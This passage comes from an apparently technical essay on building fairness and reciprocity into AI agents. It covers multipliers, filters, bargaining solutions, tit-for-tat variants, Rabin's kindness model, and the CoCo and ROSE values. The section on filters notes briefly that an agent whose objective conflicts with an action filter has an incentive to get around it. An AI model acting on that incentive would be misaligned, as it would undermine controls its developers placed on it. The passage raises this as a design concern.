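The small number η sets how fast λ changes. After each change, the agent maximises (100 − *b*) + λ × (2*b* − 40). The correct value of λ is 0.5, because each point guaranteed to B takes half a point from A. But at that value the agent is indifferent between all divisions, so it has no reason to stay at 20 hours.

Suppose η is 0.001, λ starts at 0.41 and the agent always picks its best division. B gets 0, 0, 0, 70, 0, 0 and 70 hours in the first seven rounds. Then λ is back at 0.41 and the cycle repeats. B averages 20 hours, as the constraint requires, but gets nothing in five of every seven rounds. Real learning algorithms change an agent's behavior more gradually, so the swings may be smaller.

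A curved penalty gives the agent something definite to aim for. If the objective subtracts 0.1 times the square of B's shortfall in points, the agent settles at 18.75 hours. A larger coefficient brings it closer to 20 but makes the objective steeper and harder to learn from. The penalty therefore enforces the floor only approximately, and a designer who needs it to be exact can set the target a little higher.

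A filter leaves the agent's objective unchanged and blocks unacceptable actions just before the agent takes them. In the example, it rejects any booking that would leave B with fewer than 20 hours. Machine-learning engineers call this action masking, and Garrido-Merchán compares it to game theorists' practice of discarding dominated strategies. The comparison is loose here because a player loses nothing by giving up a dominated strategy, but a fairness filter may remove the action that is best for the agent's principal. The agent then has an incentive to get around the filter.

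How well a filter works also depends on which actions it checks. Suppose A's agent learned its job without a filter and promises A's customers 95 hours of work. A filter that checks only bookings allows those promises. When the agent tries to book the hours, the filter reserves 20 for B, and A cannot deliver 15 of the hours it promised. Training the agent with the filter on would let it learn to promise less. The developer also has to choose what the agent does if the filter blocks every available action, for example whether it stops or asks a person.

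### Fairness over time

The multiplier example satisfied its constraint only on average, and averages raise a similar problem for every fairness formula. If the single slot that A and B can't share is worth 1 point to whoever gets it, a coin toss gives each party an expected 0.5 points, but afterwards one party has 1 point and the other has 0.

The result depends on when the objective applies the formula. If it multiplies the expected points, the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always giving the slot to A scores 0. If it multiplies the points after each toss and then averages the products, both policies score 0, and the agent has no reason to toss the coin. The second method, which Wei and colleagues use, is easier to build into training because a program can score each episode as it finishes. A developer could therefore choose a welfare function intending to reward coin tosses and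 still train an agent that gains nothing from them.

Repeating a coin toss only partly evens out the shares. If the agent tosses a coin for each of ten slots, the chance of a five-five split is about 25%, and there is an 11% chance that one party gets eight or more. Taking turns always gives each party five, but the agent has to remember who had the last slot. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision (the Markov property). An agent that sees only today's empty slot must either always favour the same party or choose at random.

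In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) point out that fairness often depends on the history of decisions, so a fair policy may need memory. They also distinguish fairness over the long run from fairness at regular intervals or at every moment. Two parties who alternate are exactly even after every second turn, but one is a turn ahead the rest of the time. An agent required to keep them exactly even at every moment could never give out the first turn.

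The memory can be small. One bit is enough for two parties who take turns, and for more complicated cases the developer can add a running total for each party to what the agent observes. Hughes and colleagues use running scores of this kind, but theirs fade. With *d* at 0.97, an apple from 100 steps ago counts for less than a twentieth of a new one, so the agent's guilt penalty for an old advantage soon becomes negligible.

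Wei and colleagues' agents instead try to make future rewards more equal, partly because past rewards can reflect luck. Suppose A has had eight slots and B two, with ten still to come. Equalising the future slots gives each party five more, for a final count of 13 to 7. Equalising the total gives A two more and B eight, for 10 each. Which split is fair depends on how A got its early lead. For example, if B was on holiday and didn't want the early slots, it doesn't need to be compensated for them.

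### Enforcing a bargaining rule at the point of use

The learning methods above all shape an agent only in advance. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) also correct a model while it produces its answer. Their model takes in a few facts about each side of a negotiation, including what it would get without a deal, and proposes a utility between 0 and 1 for each side. It is a diffusion model, so it starts with random numbers and refines them in 10 to 15 steps. During the later steps, a program calculates which small change would raise the product of the two sides' gains and keep both sides above their fallbacks, then moves the proposal in that direction.

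The researchers had already used the same fairness formula as a penalty in the second half of training. They switched off the later correction to see how much the training penalty achieved alone. The table shows the average product of gains as a percentage of the product at Nash's solution. The campsite data come from people dividing food, water and firewood, and the Deal or No Deal data from people dividing books, hats and balls.

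| Method | Computer-generated cases | Campsite | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty only | 24% | 6% | 67% |
| One adjustment at the end | 51% | 6% | 66% |
| Correction at every step | 59% | 46% | 88% |
| Correction in the later steps | 99% | 54% | 89% |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a training signal isn't enough, because the model was also trained to imitate past deals, which conflicted with the fairness formula. Human negotiators often settle for less than they could get, and a model that copies them will too. The experiment did not include a model trained on the fairness formula alone. The researchers also chose the correction's settings using the same cases they used to measure it.

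A bigger concern is that the test was easy. Singh and colleagues treat the feasible utilities as a quarter-circle with a radius of 1. If both fallbacks are zero, Nash's solution on that curve is always 0.707 for each side, with a product of 0.5. The corrected model's average product was 0.271 on the campsite data and 0.443 on Deal or No Deal. Dividing each by the model's percentage score gives 0.5, which on this curve is possible only if every fallback was zero. So a program that ignored the negotiation and always proposed 0.707 each would have scored 100% on both sets of human data. On the computer-generated cases, fallbacks were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.4, averaging 0.225. If the two sides' fallbacks were independent, the same fixed proposal would have an average product of (0.707 − 0.225)², or 0.232, which is what the corrected model achieved. The correction clearly overrode habits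 the model had learned from people, but the results don't establish that the corrected model can find Nash's solution to a particular negotiation.

Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, claims that designing the training signal cannot reliably produce fair behavior. He cites three earlier studies. In one, training for individual reward destroyed the balance between the two sides. In the other two, better-designed training or market rules led to nearly equal outcomes, which suggests that training can produce fair behavior but isn't guaranteed to.

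Singh's own model aims to put both sides above their fallbacks and give them near-equal shares, rather than to reach a bargaining solution. Without correction, it put both sides above their fallbacks in 49% of computer-generated cases, 7% of campsite cases and 4% of Deal or No Deal cases. With strong correction, the figures were 100%, 100% and 99.7%. However, the fairness penalty in the published training formula applies to the past deals in the data, not to the model's proposals. Training can't change those deals, so the penalty has no effect on what the model learns. The experiment therefore in effect compares correction with no fairness training.

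These figures also describe proposed utilities, before the items are divided. Singh counts a deal as secure if each side gets at least the value of its two favourite items out of three. On the campsite data, the proposals fell short of this standard by only 0.008 in total. But each side's two favourites are always worth at least two thirds of the whole to that side, so the two utilities must add up to at least 1.33 to meet the standard. When the program turned its proposals into actual divisions of food, water and firewood, the utilities added up to 1.07 on average, which is at least 0.26 too low. The correction had moved the proposals to utilities that the items could not provide.

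A guarantee at the point of use has to apply to the deal people actually receive, and it needs accurate fallbacks, which both papers assume the system knows. Three items can be divided in only eight ways, so an ordinary program can check every division and pick the fairest by the designer's chosen rule. Singh estimates that this search becomes slower than the model's refining steps at about 17 items. Even then, his system has to search all the divisions to turn its proposal into an actual division.

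## Making cooperation depend on how others behave

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that puts a fixed weight of 2/3 on the other player's points keeps cooperating even with someone who always defects. After 100 rounds, the agent has nothing and the defector has 500 points. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* that training a whole group on its collective reward has the same weakness, because selfish learners can live off the others' work.

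A reciprocating agent can respond to what the other party did, which requires only a record of past moves, or to what that party meant to do, which requires some idea of what the party believed and what else it could have done.

### Tit for tat and its relatives

The standard payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ. The harshest conditional rule, "grim trigger", is to cooperate until the other player defects and then to defect forever. Cooperating with someone who follows this rule earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting earns 5 points once and 1 point a round after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is 1/2 or more.

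Tit for tat is a milder strategy, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. According to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, it won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. Because its punishment is milder, it deters defection less. An opponent can defect, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and then defect again, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − δ²) in total. Steady cooperation is at least as good only if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3, which corresponds to a game lasting three rounds on average.

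These thresholds are examples of the folk theorem in game theory. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* explains it with a simpler game in which a player can give up 1 point so that the other gets *b* points. If the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. If it repeats, giving can also be an equilibrium. With permanent retaliation, this requires the chance of another round to be at least 1/*b*. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

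Mistakes are a problem for tit for tat. Suppose two players using it are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other copies the defection, while the first cooperates because it saw only cooperation. They then alternate between exploiting and being exploited, averaging 2.5 points each a round. Another mistake can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game with rare mistakes, they spend half their time alternating, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. Each averages 2.25 points a round, instead of the 3 they would get if both always cooperated.

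Generous tit for tat forgives some defections at random, but if it forgives too often, opponents gain by defecting. An opponent who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round unless the generous player forgives. If *q* is the chance of forgiveness, the expected loss is 3(1 − *q*), which is at least 2 only if *q* is at most 1/3. When *q* is 1/3, a mistake between two generous players disrupts cooperation for an average of three rounds, including the round of the mistake.

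Other rules handle mistakes differently. A player using "tit for two tats" retaliates only after the other player defects twice in a row. A player using "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches otherwise. The table compares the rules in very long games.

| Rule | What follows one mistake between two players using it | Its average against a permanent defector | The best average an opponent can get |
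|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Permanent defection | 1 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | Alternating exploitation | 1 | 3 |
| Generous tit for tat (*q* = 1/3) | Cooperation returns after about three rounds | 0.67 | 3 |
| Tit for two tats | Cooperation continues | 1 | 4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 0.5 | 3 |

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes tit for two tats as more forgiving than tit for tat while still resistant to exploitation. It does resist a permanent defector, but an opponent who defects every second round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points, while the forgiving player averages 1.5. With the same payoffs, a permanent defector facing win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 and 1 alternately. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so the defector has no reason to start cooperating.

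Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, let simple strategies compete in a version of the game where players take turns and sometimes make errors. The populations settled into one of three equilibria, in which everyone defected, everyone followed grim trigger, or a mixture of strategies sustained cooperation. The dominant strategy in the cooperative mixture punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again, even if the opponent has defected again.

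### Responding to intentions

Copying moves ignores the reasons behind them. The best-known formula that includes reasons comes from Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. It measures a player's kindness by comparing what the player gives the other with what it could have given. Suppose player *i* expects player *j* to make a certain move. Among the outcomes that *i* can then choose, let *h* be the most that *j* could get, *m* the least, and *l* the least that *j* could get without any waste. The fair amount is halfway between *h* and *l*, and

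kindness of *i* to *j* = (what *j* gets − (*h* + *l*)/2) / (*h* − *m*)

If *i* can't affect what *j* gets, *i*'s kindness is zero. Each player then maximises

own points + (how kind the other seems) × (1 + own kindness to the other)

Being kind in return raises this total when the other player seems kind, and being unkind raises it when the other seems unkind, because that factor is then negative.

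To see what this does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, multiply all the payoffs by a number X. Suppose both players expect cooperation. Either one could give the other 3X by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so the fair amount is 1.5X. Cooperating has a kindness of (3X − 1.5X)/3X = ½, and defecting has a kindness of −½. Each sees the other as kind, at ½, so the totals are:

- for cooperating, 3X + ½ × (1 + ½) = 3X + 0.75
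- for defecting, 5X + ½ × (1 − ½) = 5X + 0.25

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if X is at most 0.25. At X = 0.1, cooperating yields 1.05 and defecting yields 0.75, but with the ordinary payoffs (X = 1), cooperating yields 3.75 and defecting yields 5.25. Rabin's own example uses slightly different payoffs but has the same limit.

Reciprocity matters less here as the stakes rise because the points grow and the kindness terms don't. Rabin intended this. He expects most people to refuse 10 cents when someone else keeps 90, but to accept $1 million when someone else keeps $9 million. That may be realistic, but it's a poor property for an agent that negotiates large contracts. A developer could multiply the kindness term by a constant κ, which raises the limit to κ/4, and make κ larger when more is at stake. The developer would then have to decide how much reciprocity is worth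 in money.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes, since each player expects the other to be unkind and is happy to be unkind in return. So two agents with the same reciprocal objective can cooperate or defect, depending on what each expects. By contrast, a fixed weight on the other player's points can't make an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in this game. Rabin proves more generally that no game guarantees the players will part with good feelings.

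Judging kindness by intentions matters most when the other player has no choice. If that player can only cooperate, its kindness is zero under Rabin's formula, and the agent defects. This seems too harsh, since someone forced to help has still helped. Falk and Fischbacher's *A theory of reciprocity* uses a broader measure of kindness that counts both the outcome and the intention behind it.

Rabin's model covers two players who each choose a complete plan in advance, which causes problems when they move in turn. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) consider a Prisoner's Dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move. Rabin's model allows an equilibrium in which the second player plans to cooperate whatever the first player does. Because the first player cooperates, the second never has to carry out the plan to cooperate after a defection.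 In laboratory experiments, subjects almost never cooperated after the other player had defected.

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, each player updates its view of the other's kindness after every move and chooses its best action from that point. If the first player defects, a second player who had expected kindness would then see the first as unkind and retaliate. The model also applies to more than two players.

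Reciprocity still depends on what players believe about each other's beliefs. In one example, the first player can end the game, which gives the second player 1 point, or let the second player choose between two options. Letting the second player choose is kind if the first player expects it to pick the option that gives it 2 points, and unkind if the first player expects it to pick the option that gives it less than 1. An agent therefore needs to know what the first player expected to judge whether the move was kind.

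### Reciprocity in learning agents

A program can reciprocate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by copying the other player's move, because the moves are labelled "cooperate" and "defect". In most environments, actions have no such labels, and helping someone may take many steps. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding learning agents for reciprocating the effects of others' actions.

Eccles and colleagues trained two kinds of agent together in 2019. "Innovators" maximised their own reward. "Imitators" did so too, but received an extra reward for matching an innovator's niceness:

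extra reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

Niceness is a running total of how much an agent's actions have raised or lowered another agent's expected future reward, with older actions counting for less. In one version, the researchers chose a measure by hand, such as the amount of waste an agent had recently removed. In the other, a neural network learned from the imitator's own rewards which of the innovator's actions helped or hurt the imitator. Unlike the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, these imitators did not need to see other agents' rewards.

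The researchers first tested pairs of agents in Coins, a game on a five-by-five grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The network learned this difference well, giving an average score of −0.35 to taking a coin of the other player's colour and almost exactly zero to everything else. Pairs with an imitator took fewer of each other's coins and scored more points than selfish pairs.

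The imitators still did worse than an earlier method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which trains one cooperative policy and one selfish policy beforehand and switches between them. Eccles and colleagues think its sharp switches made the consequences of defecting easier for the other player to learn, while their imitators responded more gradually. But the earlier method needs a good model of the environment and a clear idea of what full cooperation looks like. In a game where some agents should clean while others pick apples, there may be several equally good ways to cooperate.

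In the larger games Cleanup and Harvest, one innovator learned alongside four imitators. In Cleanup, the innovator led regular trips to remove waste and the imitators joined in, so everyone had more apples. In Harvest, selfish groups picked most of their apples early in each episode, while groups with imitators spread their picking out more and collected more in total.

The innovators hadn't learned to value cleaning for its own sake. When the researchers put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and continued training, they soon stopped cleaning. Groups trained simply to copy the innovator's actions did no better than selfish ones. Cooperation depended on imitators responding to the innovator's behavior within the same episode.

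Four of the five agents in these groups were reciprocators, so the experiments provide little evidence about one reciprocator among four selfish agents. The squared penalty discourages an imitator from being nicer than the innovator, so an imitator makes a poor leader. The learned version works only when both agents have the same observations, actions and payoffs, because the imitator uses the same network to judge its own behavior and the innovator's.

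Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, tried a reward that works more like a ledger. Their "Reciprocator" measures the influence of an action as the change it makes to the other party's expected future reward, compared with what the acting agent usually does. It then keeps a balance:

new balance = old balance + counterpart's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the counterpart

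At each step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the old balance times the influence of its current action on the counterpart.

Suppose a counterpart has improved the agent's prospects by 2 points. If the agent does something worth 1.5 points to the counterpart, it gets an extra reward of 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the balance falls from 2 to 0.5. If the counterpart had instead worsened the agent's prospects by 2 points, an action that set the counterpart back 1 point would earn an extra reward of −2 × −1 = 2 and move the balance toward zero, from −2 to −1.

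Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation scores about −1 per round and mutual defection about −2. One of its opponents was MFOS, a method that learns over thousands of training runs how to steer other learners.

| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
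| Reciprocator and ordinary learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Ordinary learner and MFOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| Reciprocator and MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |

MFOS badly exploited the ordinary learner but gained only a small advantage over the Reciprocator. In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in published results for an earlier method that has to model how its opponent learns.

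The ledger measures influence against usual behavior, so a counterpart who always does the same harmful thing eventually appears to have no influence. The researchers update their estimate of usual behavior slowly, partly so that opponents can't manipulate it. Even so, when a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner through sampled rounds, its rate of cooperation rose and fell. As the learner became predictable, the extra reward shrank and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more, which made the extra reward matter again.

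Higher stakes make reciprocity matter more relative to ordinary reward, the opposite of their effect in Rabin's model. Doubling every payoff doubles both the balance and the influence of each action, so it quadruples the extra reward while only doubling the ordinary one. Zhou and colleagues chose the weight between the two rewards by hand, so a weight that works for small trades could make an agent put far too much emphasis on reciprocating in large ones. Their agents could see each other's rewards, as the inequity-averse agents could. Researchers have since applied a related method, Advantage Alignment, to language models.

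### Making fairness pay for a selfish opponent

In a long game, tit for tat gives both players almost the same average score whatever the opponent does, because the opponent can exploit tit for tat at most one more time than tit for tat exploits the opponent. An opponent who wants a higher score therefore has to raise both scores, and the highest average they can both get is 3, from mutual cooperation.

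In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that tit for tat belongs to a larger family, called zero-determinant strategies, that let one player fix a relationship between the two scores. The relationship needn't be a fair one. An extortioner could hold its own gain above mutual defection at three times the opponent's:

(extortioner's average − 1) = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

With the standard payoffs, the extortioner can do this by cooperating 11/13 of the time after mutual cooperation, half the time after the opponent exploited it, 7/26 of the time after it exploited the opponent, and never after mutual defection. An opponent who always cooperates averages 1.91 points per round, while the extortioner averages 3.73. But an opponent who always defects averages 1, so a purely selfish opponent still does best by always cooperating. Extortioners do badly against each other, since after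 one round of mutual defection neither ever cooperates again.

In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (PNAS, 2025), McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues trained an agent to use the same kind of control to keep scores equal. The agent, which they call an enforcer, learns to choose later actions that offset any gap between the two players' rewards, rather than to maximise its own score.

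The idea is easiest to follow in a game where each player can sacrifice 1 point to give the other 3. If the opponent gives and the enforcer doesn't, the enforcer gains 3 and the opponent loses 1, putting the enforcer 4 points ahead. The enforcer can close this gap by giving in the next round. If the opponent doesn't give, the enforcer shouldn't either. In this game, keeping the scores equal leads directly to tit for tat. In more complicated games, a second neural network helps the enforcer track gaps that it can close only several steps later.

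The enforcer learned by playing 100 opponents with random fixed strategies, one after another, in games that lasted 100 rounds on average. By the end, the scores an opponent could reach lay almost on a straight line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The method also worked in a game where players could give a small gift, which took 1 point from the giver and added 3 to the receiver, or a large gift, which took 2.5 and added 4. Each player gained 2 points if both gave small gifts and 1.5 if both gave large ones. The enforcer made small gifts the opponent's best choice, although its designers had asked only for equal scores.

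Aligning incentives didn't guarantee that the opponent would learn to cooperate. In a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only occasional rounds gave any reward, average scores across 100 runs rose slowly. Some selfish learners found the cooperative outcome quickly, but others struggled, even though cooperating would have benefited them.

Equal scores are a reasonable standard of fairness only when the players have interchangeable positions, and McAvoy and colleagues limit their study to such games. In the machine-time example, equal points would mean the egalitarian division, which depends on the units. An enforcer also can't stop an opponent from defecting if the opponent is willing to accept a low score. If the opponent always defects, both get 1 point, which meets the enforcer's aim of equal scores.

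The researchers also tried a generous target, under which the enforcer would fall short of the full cooperative score by twice as much as the opponent, but no strategy could enforce that exactly in their game. Training towards it still made mutual small gifts the opponent's best option, so a company might be able to encourage cooperation without insisting on equality at every stage. Extortion also makes cooperation the opponent's best option, but the extortioner takes most of the gain. A developer who tests only whether an agent's counterparts cooperate could mistake one for the other.

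### Accidents and excuses

Suppose a supplier delivers late because a motorway has closed. A tit-for-tat buyer delays its next payment, just as it would if the supplier had sold the goods to someone else. A Reciprocator would do much the same, because it counts the effect of the delay and ignores the reason. Rabin's formula does not treat the supplier as unkind if it could not have delivered on time. But to apply the formula, the buyer's agent has to know what the supplier could have done, and the supplier has a reason to claim that it had no choice.

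An apology can help if the player making it gives up enough. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015) studied simulated populations in which players made agreements and sometimes broke them by mistake. Forgiveness survived when apologies were sincere, meaning that the player apologising made a large enough sacrifice. Under the standard payoffs, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, so if giving up 1 point as an apology always restores cooperation, the player can defect, apologise and still come out ahead. Giving the other player 3 points would remove the temptation and fully compensate them.

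An agent can get some protection by forgiving defections at random, as in generous tit for tat, but this treats honest and dishonest counterparts alike. *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity* describes a variant that never forgives the first defection and then decides how often to forgive based on how the opponent has behaved. Never forgiving the first defection discourages people from testing the agent for weakness, but it also guarantees a bad start with anyone whose first defection was an honest mistake.

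### Feuds

Each side in a dispute may think the other's last move was worse than it was. Suppose a dispute starts with 1 point of harm. If each response does 1.2 times as much harm as the move before it, the tenth response does about 6 points. If each does 0.8 times as much, the tenth does about 0.1 and the dispute fades.

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, limit how strongly an agent responds to a partner's behavior. In their model, an agent compares the partner's recent cooperation with a baseline and responds to the difference, *x*, in proportion to tanh(κ*x*). This function is nearly a straight line for small *x* but always stays between −1 and 1. They also average the partner's behavior over a limited number of recent periods and weaken the response when trust is low. Their simulations showed punishment after defection in every configuration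 and forgiveness in 87.9%, although they tested only their own model, not independent agents.

Limiting the size of each response stops a feud from growing indefinitely, but doesn't end it. If both sides answer an offence of size *x* with a response of size tanh(1.2*x*), and nothing else changes, a small dispute grows until each response is about 0.66 and stays there. To end the feud, responses to small offences have to be smaller than the offences, and old grievances have to fade. A longer memory doesn't necessarily help agents cooperate.

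Responding to intentions can start feuds too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. In Rabin's version, each gets X if both swerve and −2X if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2X. Under his utility formula, a crash is an equilibrium whenever X is below ½, because each driver believes the other wants to hurt them and would rather crash than give way. Feuds can arise without real malice if the parties disagree about what is fair.

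### Known last rounds

If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither gains by cooperating in it. That means cooperating in the ninth round can't affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Tit for tat therefore depends on uncertainty about when the relationship will end. In the standard game, the chance of another round must stay at 2/3 or more.

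People don't always reason this way, and an agent with Rabin's objective may not either, since it can cooperate in a single round if the stakes are small enough. A developer could also treat all the copies of an agent as one long-lived player. A seller who deals with the agent only once might still behave well if other copies will remember, and the developer has a reason to keep each copy honest because sellers can warn one another.

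### Large groups

In a large group, withdrawing cooperation punishes everyone. Suppose each of ten people can contribute 1 point, which gives every member, including the contributor, 0.3 points. Someone who skips a contribution gains 0.7 points. If one other member responds by skipping the next contribution, the free rider loses only 0.3 points, so it takes three members to cancel the gain. The group loses 6 points in total from their response, and most of that loss falls on people who did nothing wrong.

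Mistakes also become more common as groups grow. If each of ten members accidentally fails to pay 2% of the time, someone fails in about 18% of rounds, so a rule that stops cooperation after any failure would be triggered often. Fining the person responsible avoids punishing the rest, but somebody has to identify that person and pay to impose the fine. McAvoy and colleagues leave open whether one agent can align incentives in groups of more than two.

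Agents that deal with thousands of strangers may never meet the same one twice. Indirect reciprocity can support cooperation in some of these cases, because a person who receives help from one party may help another. Chuan and Zhang (2024), in *Pay It Forward*, tested this with games in which people could give to strangers after receiving a gift from somebody else. Both altruism and indirect reciprocity increased giving, while a dislike of inequality reduced it. But passing kindness on does not deter a stranger who keeps every gift. To deter one, an agent needs to know how the stranger has treated others, and a stranger can escape a bad record by opening a new account.

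## Withstanding threats and rival ideas of fairness

In version two of the machine-time example, A runs 40 hours and B runs 20 if they reach no agreement, and Nash's rule gives B 40 hours. Now suppose A finds a way to take 15 of B's 20 hours if the talks fail. A has no use for those hours and would leave them idle. B would then run only 5 hours without a deal, the disagreement point moves from (40, 40) to (40, 10), and Nash's rule maximises this product of gains:

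(60 − *b*) × (2*b* − 10)

where *b* is B's hours. The product is largest at 32.5 hours, so B loses 7.5 hours, or 15 points, and A gains 7.5 points. A never has to carry out the threat.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same result, and the egalitarian rule does worse, cutting B's hours from 33.3 to 23.3. Only the utilitarian rule is unaffected by the threat.

A threat can benefit A even when carrying it out would hurt A too. If A would lose 10 points by taking B's hours, the disagreement point is (30, 10) and B gets 37.5 hours, which is still less than 40. Under Nash's rule, this threat benefits A whenever A would lose less than half as many points as B if it were carried out. An agent that applies the rule honestly therefore rewards anyone who finds a way to hurt its principal at little loss to themselves.

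A threat, in the narrower sense, is an action that someone would plan only to influence somebody else. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), a reader gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. This isn't a threat in that sense, because the bank would do it for its own benefit, whether or not a warning changed the owner's mind. Similarly, if A had customers waiting for B's 15 hours, taking those hours would be ordinary competition.

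### The CoCo value

The CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive") builds threats into the division openly. It applies to two players who can pay each other. Let T be the largest total they can reach together, and imagine a contest in which each tries to maximise its own score minus the other's. If player 1 finishes that contest ahead by D, then

- player 1 gets T/2 + D/2
- player 2 gets T/2 − D/2

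The formula needs a common unit. Hours work here because each hour A gives up is an hour B can use, and the total is 100. Without the threat, the contest leaves A with 40 hours and B with 20, so D is 20 and B gets 50 − 10 = 40 hours. With the threat, it leaves A with 40 and B with 5, so D is 35 and B gets 50 − 17.5 = 32.5 hours.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor objects that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. If one player gains an option that it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value lets the first player demand $500 for not using it.

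The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a certain list of axioms, so a designer who wants a different solution has to drop one of the axioms. Diffractor drops the axiom that having more options should never leave a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, a sensible opponent swerves for a car that was built without a steering wheel. If the car's owner installs one, the opponent can start demanding that the owner swerve sometimes. So it can be reasonable to be less generous to someone who could have acted differently than to someone who couldn't.

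Diffractor first suggested changing the fallback so that each player's plan for failed talks had to be a best response to the other's plan. The players would then split the surplus equally. If A lost even one point by taking B's hours, doing so would not be a best response, and the disagreement point would return to (40, 40). But many games have several such fallbacks, and there is no rule for choosing among them. If A loses nothing by carrying out the threat, both (40, 40) and (40, 10) qualify. One reader also noted that players would have an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining. A developer could train an agent to enjoy taking other people's hours, and its threat would then count as sincere.

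### The ROSE value

The same author later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. For two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

1. Find T, the largest total the players can reach together.
2. Suppose player 1 commits to a strategy first and player 2 simply does what is best for itself. Player 1 can pay player 2 just enough to maximise the total instead, and keep the rest. What player 1 keeps is the largest total possible under its strategy, minus the most that player 2 could get for itself under that strategy. Call the highest amount player 1 can keep in this way S₁.
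3. Swap the players to find S₂.
4. Give player 1 T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2 and player 2 the rest. This is the average of the results from the two orders.

In the machine-time example without threats, if A goes first, it can offer a contract that leaves B with the 20 hours B could run anyway, so S₁ is 80. If B goes first, it can leave A with 40, so S₂ is 60. A gets 50 + 10 = 60 hours and B gets 40.

If A has a button that destroys 15 hours of B's output whether or not they reach a deal, pressing it lowers B's best result from 20 hours to 5, but also lowers the total from 100 to 85. A can still keep only 85 − 5 = 80 hours, so A gains nothing by pressing it.

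By contrast, the threat to take B's hours only if talks fail lowers what B gets by refusing but leaves the total at 100. A can therefore keep 95 hours by going first, and B's share falls to 32.5, just as it does under CoCo. The author acknowledges that conditional threats like this still benefit whoever makes them, and leaves open whether a better version could stop them. ROSE does limit the damage, as the last row of the table shows.

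| What A can do to B | B's share under CoCo | B's share under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Destroy 15 hours of B's output, deal or no deal | 32.5 | 40 |
| Take 15 of B's hours if talks fail | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Wipe data worth 100 hours to B if talks fail | −10 | 30 |

Under CoCo, the threat to B's data would leave B with no hours and owing A the equivalent of 10 more. Under ROSE, the most A can demand by going first is all 100 hours, so B keeps 30 however terrible the threat is.

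Resisting threats has a drawback, because refusing to give something away can look much like a threat. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only hand it to Alice or throw it away. Under ROSE, Alice pays one cent, which is enough to make the baker prefer selling the loaf to throwing it away. To recover the cost of the flour, the baker has to make the deal before baking.

With more than two players, the obvious extension treats each coalition as one large player and then uses the Shapley value, but this can give a player less than they could secure alone. The author's example is a bomb in a shared house, treated as a player that scores 0 by exploding and −1 by holding off. The extension gives the bomb a score only slightly above −1, so it would do better by exploding. The revised definition puts the players in a random order, lets each extract surplus from those who come later,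 and averages over every order. This guarantees each player at least what they could secure alone. The author has not proved that a suitable division always exists when players can't pay each other. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE points, so the players would have to bargain again over which one to use.

### Two fair agents that can't agree

Agents can also fail to reach a deal when neither makes a threat. Suppose, in version one of the machine-time example, that A's developer chose equal gains and B's developer chose Nash's rule. A's agent claims 66.7 hours for A, and B's agent claims 50 for B. The claims total 116.7 hours, but only 100 are available, and each agent sees the other as greedy.

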